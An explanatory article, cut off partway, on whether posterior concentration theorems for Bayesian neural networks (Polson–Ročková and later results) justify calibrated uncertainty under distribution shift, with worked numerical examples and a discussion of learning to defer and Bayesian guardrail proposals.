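# Do concentration theorems for Bayesian neural networks guarantee calibrated uncertainty under distribution shift?

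## Background: Bayesian neural networks, calibration and distribution shift

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has one fitted value for each weight. Bayes' rule updates that distribution on training data, and the remaining spread gives an error bar for every prediction. MacKay (1992) and Neal (1995) first developed the approach, according to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). Since 2018, statisticians have proved that, for suitably built networks, the updated distribution concentrates around the function that generated the data as the dataset grows. The question is whether these results also justify trusting the error bars on inputs unlike any in the training data.

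The answer matters wherever software uses its own confidence to decide whether to consult a person. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a disease-diagnosis network that should hand control to a doctor when its confidence is low. Researchers call the general scheme learning to defer. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), a classifier proposes a label and a second component, the rejector, either keeps that label or passes the input to an expert, depending on which of the two is more likely to be right. A simple version of this rule, a baseline in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), keeps the classifier's answer when its confidence is at least 0.5 and otherwise asks an expert. Suppose a network under this rule is given a kind of scan absent from its training data, outputs a confidence of 0.95 on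 each, and is right 40% of the time. The doctor would see none of those scans, but would see all of them if the network's confidence were 0.4, matching its accuracy.

Some proposals for safer AI agents also need a Bayesian posterior that remains uncertain where data are scarce, though none is specifically about distributions over network weights. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a Bayesian agent that yields control to a trusted mentor, possibly a human operator, whenever its predicted value drops below a fixed threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from results on posterior consistency (the posterior settles on the truth as data accumulate) and derives bounds on the probability that an action causes harm, which a guardrail could use to reject the action. The simpler bound requires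 independent observations from one fixed distribution and a prior that gives the truth some weight. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior and letting the surrounding software withhold an answer and fall back on a safe policy. They acknowledge that the posterior itself can be mistaken if the prior is bad, the data are few or the model leaves out the truth.

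### Prior, likelihood, posterior and prediction

A very small network is enough to show the machinery. It has one input $x$, two hidden units and one output:

$$f_w(x) = v_1\max(0,\,u_1x+b_1) + v_2\max(0,\,u_2x+b_2) + c.$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is standard in modern networks. The weights $w$ are the seven numbers $u_1, b_1, v_1, u_2, b_2, v_2, c$, and each setting of them gives one curve made of straight pieces, with at most two kinks.

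The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over weights before any data come in; a common choice makes each weight an independent standard normal variable. Anyone who draws a $w$ from the prior and plots $f_w$ gets a random curve, so a prior over weights is also a prior over functions. The likelihood gives the probability of the data under each setting. If the outputs equal the function plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then for a dataset $D$ of $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$

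$$p(D\mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} N\big(y_i;\, f_w(x_i),\, \sigma^2\big),$$

where $N(y;\mu,\sigma^2)$ is the normal density with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

$$p(w\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

Settings whose curves pass close to the data gain probability at the expense of the rest. The denominator only makes the total equal one. To predict the output $y_*$ at a new input $x_*$, the method averages over every setting, weighted by its posterior probability:

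$$p(y_*\mid x_*, D) = \int p(y_*\mid x_*, w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

Two different things widen this averaged prediction. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate them with the law of total variance, which for the small network comes to

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_*\mid x_*, D) = \sigma^2 + \mathrm{Var}_{w\mid D}\big(f_w(x_*)\big).$$

The first term is noise in the outputs, often called aleatoric uncertainty, which more data will not remove. The second is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the function itself. If $\sigma = 0.3$ and three draws from the posterior predict 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 at some input, the noise variance is 0.09, the variance among the draws is about 0.03, and the total standard deviation is about 0.34. If the draws predict 0, 2 and 4 at another input, the noise term stays the same but the epistemic term rises to about 2.7. A user would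 like the epistemic term to rise in this way wherever the training data give little guidance.

The epistemic term measures only disagreement among the functions the model can represent. If no setting of the seven weights can reproduce the true curve, extra data will make the draws agree but leave them all wrong in the same places. Haußmann and colleagues count this error, which they call model bias or misspecification, as epistemic too, but the formula has no term for it.

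### A fixed truth and repeated datasets

Bayes' rule takes the data as given and treats the weights as random. The concentration theorems swap the roles. They fix one true function $f_0$, unknown to the user, and imagine that nature generates dataset after dataset from it:

$$Y_i = f_0(x_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,n,$$

with fresh noise $\varepsilon_i$ each time. Every dataset has its own posterior, so the posterior becomes a random object, and a statistician can ask how it behaves on a typical dataset. This is the frequentist reading of a Bayesian method, and it makes no claim that $f_0$ was ever a draw from the prior.

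In this framework, posterior concentration means that as $n$ grows, nearly all posterior probability lies in a neighbourhood of $f_0$ whose radius shrinks to zero. The speed of shrinkage, $\varepsilon_n$, is the concentration rate. Its natural benchmark is the minimax rate, the best worst-case speed that any method can reach for functions of a given smoothness. The meaning of concentration depends on the distance used to define the neighbourhood. In *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, Polson and Ročková (2018) prove concentration for networks with most weights set to zero, and they measure distance by averaging the squared gap between two functions over the training inputs.

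### Small error, coverage and calibration

People say "the uncertainty is good" about at least three separate properties, and concentration bears on them very unequally.

A prediction has small error when it is close to the truth, regardless of the width of its error bar. Suppose the true value at some input is 2.00 and the posterior mean is 2.05. The error is 0.05, but an interval from 2.04 to 2.06 would exclude the true value and greatly overstate the precision of the estimate.

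A 95% credible set holds 95% of the posterior probability given the observed dataset. Its coverage is the share of repeated datasets, all generated from the same true function $f_0$, for which the set contains $f_0$. The two percentages can differ. For example, if a single observation $y$ is normal with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and $\theta$ has a standard normal prior, then the posterior is normal with mean $y/2$ and variance $1/2$, and the 95% credible interval is $y/2 \pm 1.39$. Over repeated observations, this interval contains $\theta$ about 99% of the time if $\theta = 0$ but only about 41% of the time if $\theta = 3$. Coverage is exactly 95% when averaged over values of $\theta$ drawn from the prior, but a user's data come from one fixed $\theta$, so the coverage at that value is the one that applies. In this example, coverage approaches 95% as the number of observations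 grows, but it may not when the unknown is a whole function.

It also matters whether an interval is for the next measurement or for the value of $f_0$. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $f_0$ known almost perfectly, a 95% interval for the next measurement still extends about 0.59 on either side, while an interval for the value of $f_0$ could be tiny. Haußmann and colleagues concentrate on intervals for measurements because anyone with fresh data can check them. Experimenters can directly check coverage of $f_0$ only in simulations, where they chose $f_0$ themselves.

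A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A perfectly calibrated classifier can still be nearly useless, such as one that outputs 0.5 for every input on data split evenly between two classes.

### Measuring calibration

The usual summary for classifiers is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there, and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

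$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is their accuracy and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their mean confidence. If one bin has 100 predictions with mean confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and the other has 100 with mean confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$.

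The measure uses only the classifier's top-ranked label. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares this top-label calibration with a stricter condition, under which the predicted probability of every class must match its frequency. *Why Calibration Error is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (2021) gives a quantile analogue for regression, in which about 90 of 100 outcomes should fall below their predicted 90% quantiles.

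The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and errors of opposite sign within a bin cancel. Suppose a camera-based classifier gives confidence 0.9 to every image, is right on all daytime images and 80% of night images, and is tested on equal numbers of each. Its accuracy is 0.9 and its ECE is zero. If the operator then runs the same classifier only at night, the ECE is 0.1, even though the weights and the correct label for each image are the same and only the mixture of images has changed. Guo and colleagues define calibration using a probability over the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so a claim that a network is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the population of inputs.

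### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and outputs factors as $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and either factor can change between training and use. In the notation of *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), covariate shift replaces $p(x)$ with $q(x)$ and keeps $p(y\mid x)$, while concept shift keeps $p(x)$ and replaces $p(y\mid x)$ with $q(y\mid x)$.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate covariate shift with a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. They also list among its causes a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. This mismatch fits better under a changed relation between inputs and outputs, since a recorded 30 is a hot day in Celsius but below freezing in Fahrenheit. Real shifts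 often mix the two types, and a guarantee that assumes pure covariate shift does not cover them.

Under covariate shift, it matters for Bayesian networks whether the test inputs stay inside the support of the training distribution. The support is roughly the region in which the distribution can produce points; Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define it as the set of inputs whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. If the test inputs have density $2x$ on the same interval, larger values are more likely, but all inputs stay inside the support. The density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, which measures how much more likely an input is in testing than in training, never exceeds 2. If the test inputs lie between 1 and 2, they are outside the support and the ratio's denominator is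 zero.

The training data do not determine the function outside the support. The function $f_0(x) = x$ and the function that equals $x$ up to 1 and $2 - x$ beyond it give the same probability to every possible training set. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of their posterior weights therefore equals the ratio of their prior weights, however large the sample. Chen and Xia make the general point that the training distribution does not determine the conditional distribution of outputs in such regions.

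*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves "covariate shift" for test inputs that reach into regions disjoint from the training data, whereas the textbook formula covers inputs both inside and outside the support of the training distribution. Night images lie outside that support if the training process could never have produced one, which is often hard to tell when images have many thousands of pixels.

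### Ways to compute or approximate the posterior

For networks of practical size nobody can evaluate the posterior exactly, so practitioners fall back on approximations.

The cheapest keeps a single point. The MAP solution (maximum a posteriori) is the weight setting with the highest posterior density, or equivalently, as in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026), the minimiser of the negative log-posterior read as a training loss. For the small network above with its standard normal prior, that loss is

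$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f_w(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

which is squared error plus a penalty on large weights, roughly what ordinary regularised training minimises. With one setting there is no disagreement among draws, and the epistemic term vanishes at every input.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws many weight settings from the posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a moving particle, gives the particle a random momentum, follows its path over a surface defined by the posterior, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the long-run sample frequencies match the posterior. Given enough samples, HMC approximates the posterior closely, which is why Haußmann and colleagues use it as a reference for methods that need less computation. Each path needs several gradient computations over the full dataset, which is prohibitive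 for large problems.

Variational inference approximates the posterior by optimisation. The user picks a simple family of distributions, such as an independent normal for each weight, and searches for the member closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The method scales well, but the posterior almost never belongs to the family, so some bias remains.

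A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) classes it as an approximation to the posterior and notes that storage, training time and prediction time grow with the number of networks.

Polson and Ročková's theorem covers the entire exact posterior. Haußmann and colleagues warn that credible intervals from approximations may be miscalibrated even with unlimited data, so a guarantee for the exact posterior does not automatically apply to the approximations that practitioners use.

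## The 2018 concentration theorem for sparse networks, and its value at real sample sizes

Polson and Ročková cite an earlier result by Lee (2000), who proved posterior consistency for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which apply a smooth S-shaped function instead of a ReLU. Consistency doesn't indicate how much data the posterior needs, whereas Polson and Ročková proved a rate, and for deep ReLU networks.

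### The theorem and its assumptions

The data come from the model $Y_i = f_0(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$ introduced above, with independent normal noise of variance 1. The inputs are fixed points in the unit cube $[0,1]^p$, where $p$ is the number of input variables. The true function has to be Hölder smooth with some exponent $\alpha$. For $\alpha$ up to 1, this means that

$$|f_0(x) - f_0(x')| \le C\,|x-x'|^{\alpha}$$

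for some constant $C$, so $\alpha = 1$ rules out jumps and infinitely steep slopes. For larger exponents the function also needs derivatives, and the highest of them must satisfy a condition of the same kind. The theorem further assumes that $\alpha < p$ and that $f_0$ never exceeds a known bound $F$ in size.

Each network has $L$ hidden layers of width $12pN$, where the whole number $N$ sets the size. Its $T$ weights have a spike-and-slab prior. Exactly $s$ of them are non-zero, and every set of $s$ weights is equally likely. Each non-zero weight is drawn uniformly from $-1$ to $1$, and the rest are exactly zero. For the seven-weight network above and $s = 3$, there are 35 possible sets, each with prior probability 1/35.

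The network has to grow with the data. Its depth is proportional to $\log n$ and its number of non-zero weights is roughly proportional to $n^{p/(2\alpha+p)}$, so a smoother function gets a smaller network. Under these conditions, with

$$\varepsilon_n = n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+p)}(\log n)^{\delta}, \qquad \delta > 1,$$

the theorem states that

$$\Pi\big(\|f-f_0\|_n > M_n\,\varepsilon_n \,\big|\, Y_1,\dots,Y_n\big) \to 0$$

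in probability, over datasets generated from $f_0$. Here $\Pi(\cdot \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_n)$ is posterior probability, and $M_n$ is any sequence that grows without limit, however slowly. Apart from the logarithm, $\varepsilon_n$ is the minimax rate.

The distance in the theorem is

$$\|f-f_0\|_n^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-f_0(x_i)\big)^2,$$

and the sum runs over the training inputs only. If $f$ agrees with $f_0$ at all $n$ of them, the distance is zero, however far apart the two functions are elsewhere. The theorem by itself therefore puts no bound on the error at a new input, let alone one from a different distribution.

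### How the proof works

Polson and Ročková use a general method of Ghosal and van der Vaart, which reduces the theorem to three conditions on the model and the prior, all involving $n\varepsilon_n^2$. With noise variance 1, the likelihood of a function at distance $r$ from $f_0$ is typically about $\exp(-nr^2/2)$ times that of $f_0$. The conditions ensure that no other term in the calculation is large enough to cancel this penalty for functions well outside the radius.

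One condition limits the size of the model. Let $\mathcal F_n$ be a part of the model that contains all but the most complicated networks; statisticians call it a sieve. Take the functions in the sieve that lie within $\varepsilon$ of $f_0$, and let $\mathcal E$ be the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon/36$ that covers them. The condition is

$$\log \mathcal E \le n\,\varepsilon_n^2 \quad\text{for every } \varepsilon > \varepsilon_n.$$

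Any single wrong function has only a small chance of fitting the noise in a dataset better than the true function. If the model contained too many clearly different wrong functions, some would do so by chance.

The prior must also give enough probability to functions near the truth:

$$\Pi\big(\|f-f_0\|_n \le \varepsilon_n\big) \ge e^{-d\,n\varepsilon_n^2}$$

for some constant $d > 2$. The required amount is tiny because the likelihood makes up the difference. To verify the condition, Polson and Ročková take from Schmidt-Hieber (2017) a theorem that supplies one sparse network close to $f_0$. They then multiply two probabilities: that the prior picks this network's pattern of non-zero weights, and that it puts every one of those weights close enough to its target. The product is at least $\exp(-c\,n^{p/(2\alpha+p)}\log^2 n)$ for some constant $c$, and the $\log^2 n$ in it is one source of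 the logarithm in the final rate.

The last condition requires the prior probability of networks outside the sieve to be a vanishing fraction of $\exp(-(d+2)n\varepsilon_n^2)$. Their posterior probability is then negligible even if they fit the data extremely well. When the user fixes the architecture in advance, the sieve is the whole model, so the condition holds trivially.

Fixing the architecture in advance requires knowledge of $\alpha$, which users rarely have. A second version of the theorem therefore treats $N$ and $s$ as unknown and gives them the priors

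$$\pi(N) = \frac{\lambda^N}{(e^\lambda-1)\,N!}, \qquad \pi(s) \propto e^{-\lambda_s s},$$

both of which make large networks rare. The depth formula does not involve $\alpha$, so the depth stays fixed. The sieve now consists of networks below certain caps on $N$ and $s$, and a tail bound shows that the prior gives very little probability to anything above the caps. The posterior then concentrates at the same rate as before without being told $\alpha$, a property known as adaptation. As a corollary, the posterior probability of a network above either cap goes to zero, which Polson and Ročková describe as not overfitting.

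### Ten thousand observations

The theorem describes a limit, so a worked case helps to show what it gives a user. Take two input variables, $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, and set to 1 every constant that the theorem leaves free. The formulas for depth and sparsity are

$$L = 8 + (\lfloor\log_2 n\rfloor+5)(1+\lceil\log_2 p\rceil), \qquad s \le 94\,p^2(\alpha+1)^{2p}N\,(L+\lceil\log_2 p\rceil).$$

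They come from Schmidt-Hieber's approximation theorem and are the same in the March 2018 preprint and the version Polson and Ročková published at NeurIPS.

The depth is $8 + 18\times 2 = 44$ hidden layers. The size $N$ is $\sqrt{10{,}000}/\log(10{,}000) = 100/9.21$, rounded down to 10, which makes each layer 240 units wide. The full network then has 2,488,080 weights, or about 249 per observation. The bound on the number of non-zero weights is $94\times4\times16\times10\times45 = 2{,}707{,}200$, which is more than the network has, so at this sample size the theorem for sparse networks allows a network with no zeros. The bound starts to require some zeros at slightly larger samples, and at a million observations it allows 24.7 million non-zero weights out of 164 million.

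The radius $\varepsilon_n$ is $0.1 \times 9.21^\delta$, which is above 0.92 because $\delta$ exceeds 1. Suppose the true function $f_0$ stays between $-1$ and 1. The zero function is then at most 1 away from it, and usually much closer. For example, if $f_0(x) = 2x_1 - 1$ and the inputs are spread evenly, the distance is 0.58. A posterior that put all its probability on the zero function would then be well inside the radius, even though it had learned nothing.

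The radius falls to 0.44 at a million observations and reaches 0.1 only near 2.1 billion. The logarithm accounts for almost all of the increase in the required sample size, since $n^{-1/4}$ alone equals 0.1 at $n = 10{,}000$.

Even these figures make the theorem look better than it is, because the constants in the proof are far from 1. In the example, the proof's upper bound on $\log\mathcal E$ is above one billion, while $n\varepsilon_n^2$ is about 8,500. The size condition still holds in the limit, because any $\delta$ above 1 adds powers of $\log n$ that eventually exceed every constant. With $\delta = 2$, though, the proof's bound drops below $n\varepsilon_n^2$ only at roughly $10^{99}$ observations.

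The radius of 0.92 at $n = 10{,}000$ is an upper bound from a proof designed to get the power of $n$ right. The real distance could be 0.05, so the bound doesn't show that the posterior performs badly. Polson and Ročková report a small experiment with a polynomial of two variables on a grid of 40,401 points. A network with 11 layers and only 39 hidden units reached a mean squared error of 0.0112 on validation data, a typical error of about 0.11, although the polynomial takes values up to 9. For $\alpha = 1$, the theorem's radius at that sample size would be above 0.75. The comparison is rough, since they trained this network by ordinary gradient descent and computed no posterior, but it shows that a worst-case bound can be much larger than an actual error. Still, a bound as large as 0.92 means the theorem can't be cited as evidence that a particular posterior, fitted to 10,000 points, is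 close to the truth.

### Functions with jumps, and ordinary priors

Later theorems relax the 2018 theorem's assumptions one or two at a time. Lee and Lee (2022), in *Asymptotic Properties for Bayesian Neural Network in Besov Space*, widened the class of true functions. Besov spaces measure smoothness on average instead of at every point, so they include functions that are flat almost everywhere but have a few jumps. The distance is still an average over the training inputs. Their rate has the same power of $n$, with $(\log n)^{3/2}$ in place of $(\log n)^\delta$. In the two-variable example, this makes the radius 2.8 at 10,000 observations. Two functions bounded by 1 differ by at most 2, so the bound excludes none of them.

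Lee and Lee also replaced the spike-and-slab prior with shrinkage priors, which keep weights close to zero but not exactly zero. Shrinkage priors are easier to compute with because a sampler does not have to search over patterns of zeros.

Practitioners usually take a fully connected network and give every weight an independent normal prior. Kong and Kim (2024) proved the first concentration rate for this combination in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors on the weights*. Lee and Lee had warned in 2022 that the posterior under normal priors might not even be consistent.

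The obstacle was the prior-mass condition, which requires a network that approximates $f_0$ well and has enough prior probability near it. The known approximating networks either had mostly zero weights, which a normal prior never produces, or had weights that grew without limit as the approximation improved. A standard normal density at a weight of 100 is about $e^{-5000}$, and a large network may need many such weights. A heavy-tailed prior avoids this problem, since the Cauchy density at 100 is still about $3\times10^{-5}$. Kong and Kim instead proved that fully connected networks with weights below a fixed constant can approximate any Hölder function well, which makes it possible to meet the condition with a normal prior. Depth and width must still grow as the approximation becomes more accurate.

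### Heavy tails, fractional posteriors and variational approximations

In *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, Castillo and Egels (2024) draw each weight from a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the Cauchy, and multiply it by a scale factor, typically $\exp(-(\log n)^{2(1+\delta)})$ for some $\delta > 0$. At $n = 10{,}000$ this factor is below $10^{-36}$, so nearly every weight is negligible. Because of the heavy tail, a weight still has a probability of up to about $10^{-37}$ of being of ordinary size, and the prior-mass condition allows probabilities that small. With a normal distribution at the same scale, the probability would be less than $\exp(-10^{72})$.

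This prior adapts to unknown smoothness with a single fixed architecture, so the user does not have to infer the network's size, which was the demanding part of the adaptive 2018 version. The width can be $\sqrt n$ and the depth slightly more than $\log n$, which gives about ten layers of 100 units in the example.

Castillo and Egels prove their main results for a fractional posterior, which is computed by raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With a power of 0.5, 10,000 observations count for as much as 5,000 would in the ordinary posterior. They give mainly technical reasons for this choice and treat the ordinary posterior separately, with a modified prior. Standard Bayesian inference with the original prior therefore produces a different distribution from the one in their main theorem.

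The distance changes too, and this matters more for prediction. Their basic result uses a Rényi divergence, which barely registers a very large error on a small region of inputs. Once they clip every function to a known range, the result also holds for

$$\|f-f_0\|_{L^2(P_X)}^2 = \int (f-f_0)^2\,dP_X,$$

where $P_X$ is the distribution of the training inputs. The average now covers inputs that the network has not seen, provided they come from $P_X$. The logarithm is also milder. With free constants again at 1, the radius in the two-variable example is a little above 0.53, and it reaches 0.1 at about 57 million observations instead of 2.1 billion.

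Variational inference also has guarantees. *Convergence Rates of Variational Inference in Sparse Deep Learning* (Chérief-Abdellatif, 2019) starts from the sparse networks of the 2018 theorem. In that setting, the exact fractional posterior concentrates at the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, with distance averaged over the input distribution. According to Castillo and Egels, the paper also shows that a mean-field approximation, which treats the weights as independent, converges at the same near-optimal rate. Castillo and Egels prove a matching result for their heavy-tailed prior, fitting only a location and a scale for each weight.

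Even this crude approximation keeps the rate, because the rate only requires it to place its probability close to $f_0$. The approximation need not have the same spread as the exact posterior or preserve the dependence between weights. The theorem therefore supports using variational inference to estimate the function much more than using it to get error bars.

### Many inputs but few effective dimensions

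With $\alpha = 1$ and ten input variables, the minimax rate is $n^{-1/12}$, which reaches 0.1 only at $10^{12}$ observations. Because this rate limits every method, a better proof cannot improve it without a stronger assumption about $f_0$ or the inputs.

Castillo and Egels assume that $f_0$ is a composition of simpler functions, each of which depends on few variables. For example, the sum $g_1(x_1)+\dots+g_{10}(x_{10})$ has ten inputs, but each term depends on only one. With $\alpha = 1$, the rate for such a sum is $n^{-1/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. At $n = 10{,}000$, this is 0.046, compared with 0.46 for a general function of ten variables. They also prove a version for training inputs that lie on or near a low-dimensional surface inside the cube, where the rate depends on the dimension of that surface. Neither version requires the user to know the effective dimension.

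Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, obtain comparable rates for the ordinary posterior. The rates cover functions that are smoother in some directions than in others, functions with jumps, and compositions of such functions. The distance is an average over $P_X$, and the noise variance may be unknown if it lies within a known range. Of the results described here, this one is closest to what a practitioner would want. The rate's logarithmic factor is $(\log n)^{3/2}$, so in the two-variable example the radius is again 2.8 and falls to 0.1 at between six and seven trillion observations.

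The shrinkage priors in this theorem are also extreme. Nearly all the prior probability for each weight must lie within $e^{-L\log n}$ of zero, which is about $10^{-37}$ when $L = \log n$ and $n = 10{,}000$. Lee and colleagues call the condition restrictive and note that it excludes the horseshoe, a popular shrinkage prior. They leave convolutional networks and transformers, the architectures behind most image and language systems, to future work.

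### Between the theorems and a working network

In all of these theorems, the network, the prior or both depend on the sample size $n$. Under the 2018 theorem, someone who plans for 10,000 observations and then collects 20,000 has to replace a network of 44 layers of width 240 with one of 46 layers of width 336, and change the prior to match. Practitioners usually pick one architecture and one prior and keep them as data come in. The theorems instead cover a sequence of different models, and they do not bound the error of any single model at a given sample size.

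The posterior is also hard to compute. Castillo and Egels point out that sampling from an exact spike-and-slab posterior can require exploring an enormous number of patterns of zeros. A conference reviewer of Polson and Ročková called the lack of experiments a primary weakness and asked to see whether anyone could train such a network in practice. Polson and Ročková do suggest algorithms, but the main one replaces the theorem's prior with a continuous approximation. The variational theorems help only partly, because they describe the best member of the approximating family, and gradient descent on a non-convex objective may stop at a worse one.

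The true function $f_0$ need not be a network, since the proof only requires some network in the model to come close to it. The noise assumptions are stricter. Polson and Ročková assume independent normal noise with variance 1. Lee and colleagues allow an unknown variance and extend their result to binary classification, but the user must still specify the form of the noise correctly. The theorems don't cover a sensor whose errors are larger at some inputs than at others, or correlated from one reading to the next. Even when the form of the noise is correct, a credible set may not contain $f_0$.

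Finally, the theorems describe how the posterior over functions narrows, but the posterior over weights can stay wide even then. In the seven-weight network, swapping the two hidden units leaves the curve unchanged. So does doubling $u_1$ and $b_1$ while halving $v_1$, because a ReLU doubles its output when its input doubles. Even if we knew the function exactly, many weight settings would fit the data equally well.

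The uncertainty of a network's weights and the uncertainty of its predictions can move in opposite directions. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) trained graph neural networks to predict properties of molecules. Ordinary layers turn each molecule into 64 features, and a final Bayesian layer, fitted by mean-field variational inference, combines them into a prediction. On their main dataset, the average standard deviation of the final weights rose from 0.05 with 1% of the training data to 0.11 with 20%, while the uncertainty of the predictions fell. Five other molecular datasets showed the same pattern.

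The explanation lies in the formula for the predictive variance, which is approximately

$$\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i^2\,\sigma_i^2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the $i$-th weight. A large $\sigma_i$ does no harm if $z_i$ is small. Suppose there are only two features. If both equal 1 and both weights have standard deviation 0.05, the predictive standard deviation is 0.071. If the features change to 1 and 0.1, and the standard deviations to 0.02 and 0.20, the average spread of the weights rises to 0.11 but the predictive standard deviation drops to 0.028. Choi and colleagues found that their networks shifted in this way as data accumulated, with larger features on the more certain weights. When they added penalties that disrupted the pattern, predictive uncertainty went up, which supports their explanation.

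Their result shows that a practitioner cannot tell from the spread of the weights alone whether the posterior over functions has narrowed. It does not contradict the concentration theorems, because the variational fit covers only one layer and the features change as the network trains, so the final weights at 1% and at 20% of the data multiply different quantities.

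## Credible sets that shrink at the right speed and miss the true function

A posterior can concentrate around $f_0$ at the minimax rate while its 95% credible sets almost never contain $f_0$. Concentration at this rate only requires nearly all posterior probability to lie within some multiple of $\varepsilon_n$ of $f_0$. A posterior centred $4\varepsilon_n$ away from $f_0$ and $\varepsilon_n$ wide meets that requirement at every sample size, yet its credible sets miss $f_0$ every time. *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks* (Franssen and Szabó, 2022) proved a coverage theorem for deep networks with a Bayesian last layer, and its simulations came close to this situation.

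### A network with a Bayesian last layer

The procedure begins by splitting the data in two. The first part trains an ordinary deep ReLU network. The user then throws away the output weights and keeps the last hidden layer, whose $k$ units compute $k$ functions of the input, $\hat\phi_1,\dots,\hat\phi_k$. These serve as a basis for a new prior over functions,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,\hat\phi_j(x),$$

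with independent random weights $w_j$, and the second part of the data updates those weights by Bayes' rule. The user has to train only one network, and if the noise and the priors on the $w_j$ are normal, the posterior has an exact formula. The lower layers stay fixed during the update, so the posterior contains no uncertainty about the basis itself.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The inputs are uniform on the unit cube $[0,1]^d$, the noise is normal with known variance, and the user knows the Sobolev smoothness $\beta$ of $f_0$, which measures derivatives on average over the cube instead of at the worst point. The smoothness determines the number of basis functions, $k=n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$, which is about 37 for one input variable, $\beta=1$ and $n=50{,}000$ observations. Training must also produce a sparse network that fits nearly as well as the best one in its class, and gradient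 descent doesn't ensure that.

The basis functions must also be nearly orthogonal, meaning that the eigenvalues of the matrix with entries $\int\hat\phi_i\hat\phi_j$ stay between two positive constants. Franssen and Szabó motivate this condition with a pathological example. If a trained network has non-negative output, inserting a layer with a single unit just before the output can leave the network's function unchanged, but the last hidden layer then supplies only one basis function. The prior now contains only multiples of a single curve, and the posterior for the multiple narrows quickly regardless of the error in the curve's shape.

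Write $\varepsilon_n=n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ for the minimax rate. Under these assumptions the posterior concentrates at rate $\varepsilon_n\log^3 n$, with distance averaged over the uniform input distribution. The credible set is a ball around a centre $\hat f$, such as the posterior mean, with the radius $r_\alpha$ that captures a share $1-\alpha$ of the posterior probability. This radius is at most a constant times $\varepsilon_n$. The coverage guarantee, however, applies to the larger ball

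$$\big\{f:\ \|f-\hat f\|_2\le L\,\log^3(n)\,r_\alpha\big\}.$$

For any desired coverage below 100%, some constant $L$ achieves it in the limit, but the theorem doesn't supply a value for $L$.

At an ordinary sample size of $n=50{,}000$, the inflation factor $\log^3 n$ is about 1,270. With one input, $\beta=1$ and every free constant set to 1, it increases the ball's radius from 0.027 to 34. The inflated ball contains every function bounded by 1 until about 1.3 trillion observations, when its radius drops below 2.

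The proof shows where the factor comes from. Let $f^*$ be the combination of basis functions closest to $f_0$. Then

$$\|f-f_0\|_2\ \le\ \|f-f^*\|_2+\|f^*-f_0\|_2 .$$

The width of the posterior reflects the first distance on the right, which shrinks like $\varepsilon_n$. The second distance measures the part of $f_0$ that the trained basis cannot express, so no choice of the $w_j$ can reduce it. Existing theory bounds it only by a multiple of $\varepsilon_n\log^3 n$, so Franssen and Szabó inflate the ball by a factor of order $\log^3 n$. A sharper bound would allow a smaller factor, though their simulations suggest that some inflation would still be needed.

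### Zero coverage in simulation

Franssen and Szabó tested the method on two functions of one variable,

$$f_1(x)=\sum_{i\ge1}\frac{\sin(i)\cos(\pi(i-0.5)x)}{i^{1.5}},\qquad f_2(x)=\sum_{i\ge1}\frac{\sin(i^2)\cos(\pi(i-0.5)x)}{i^{1.5}},$$

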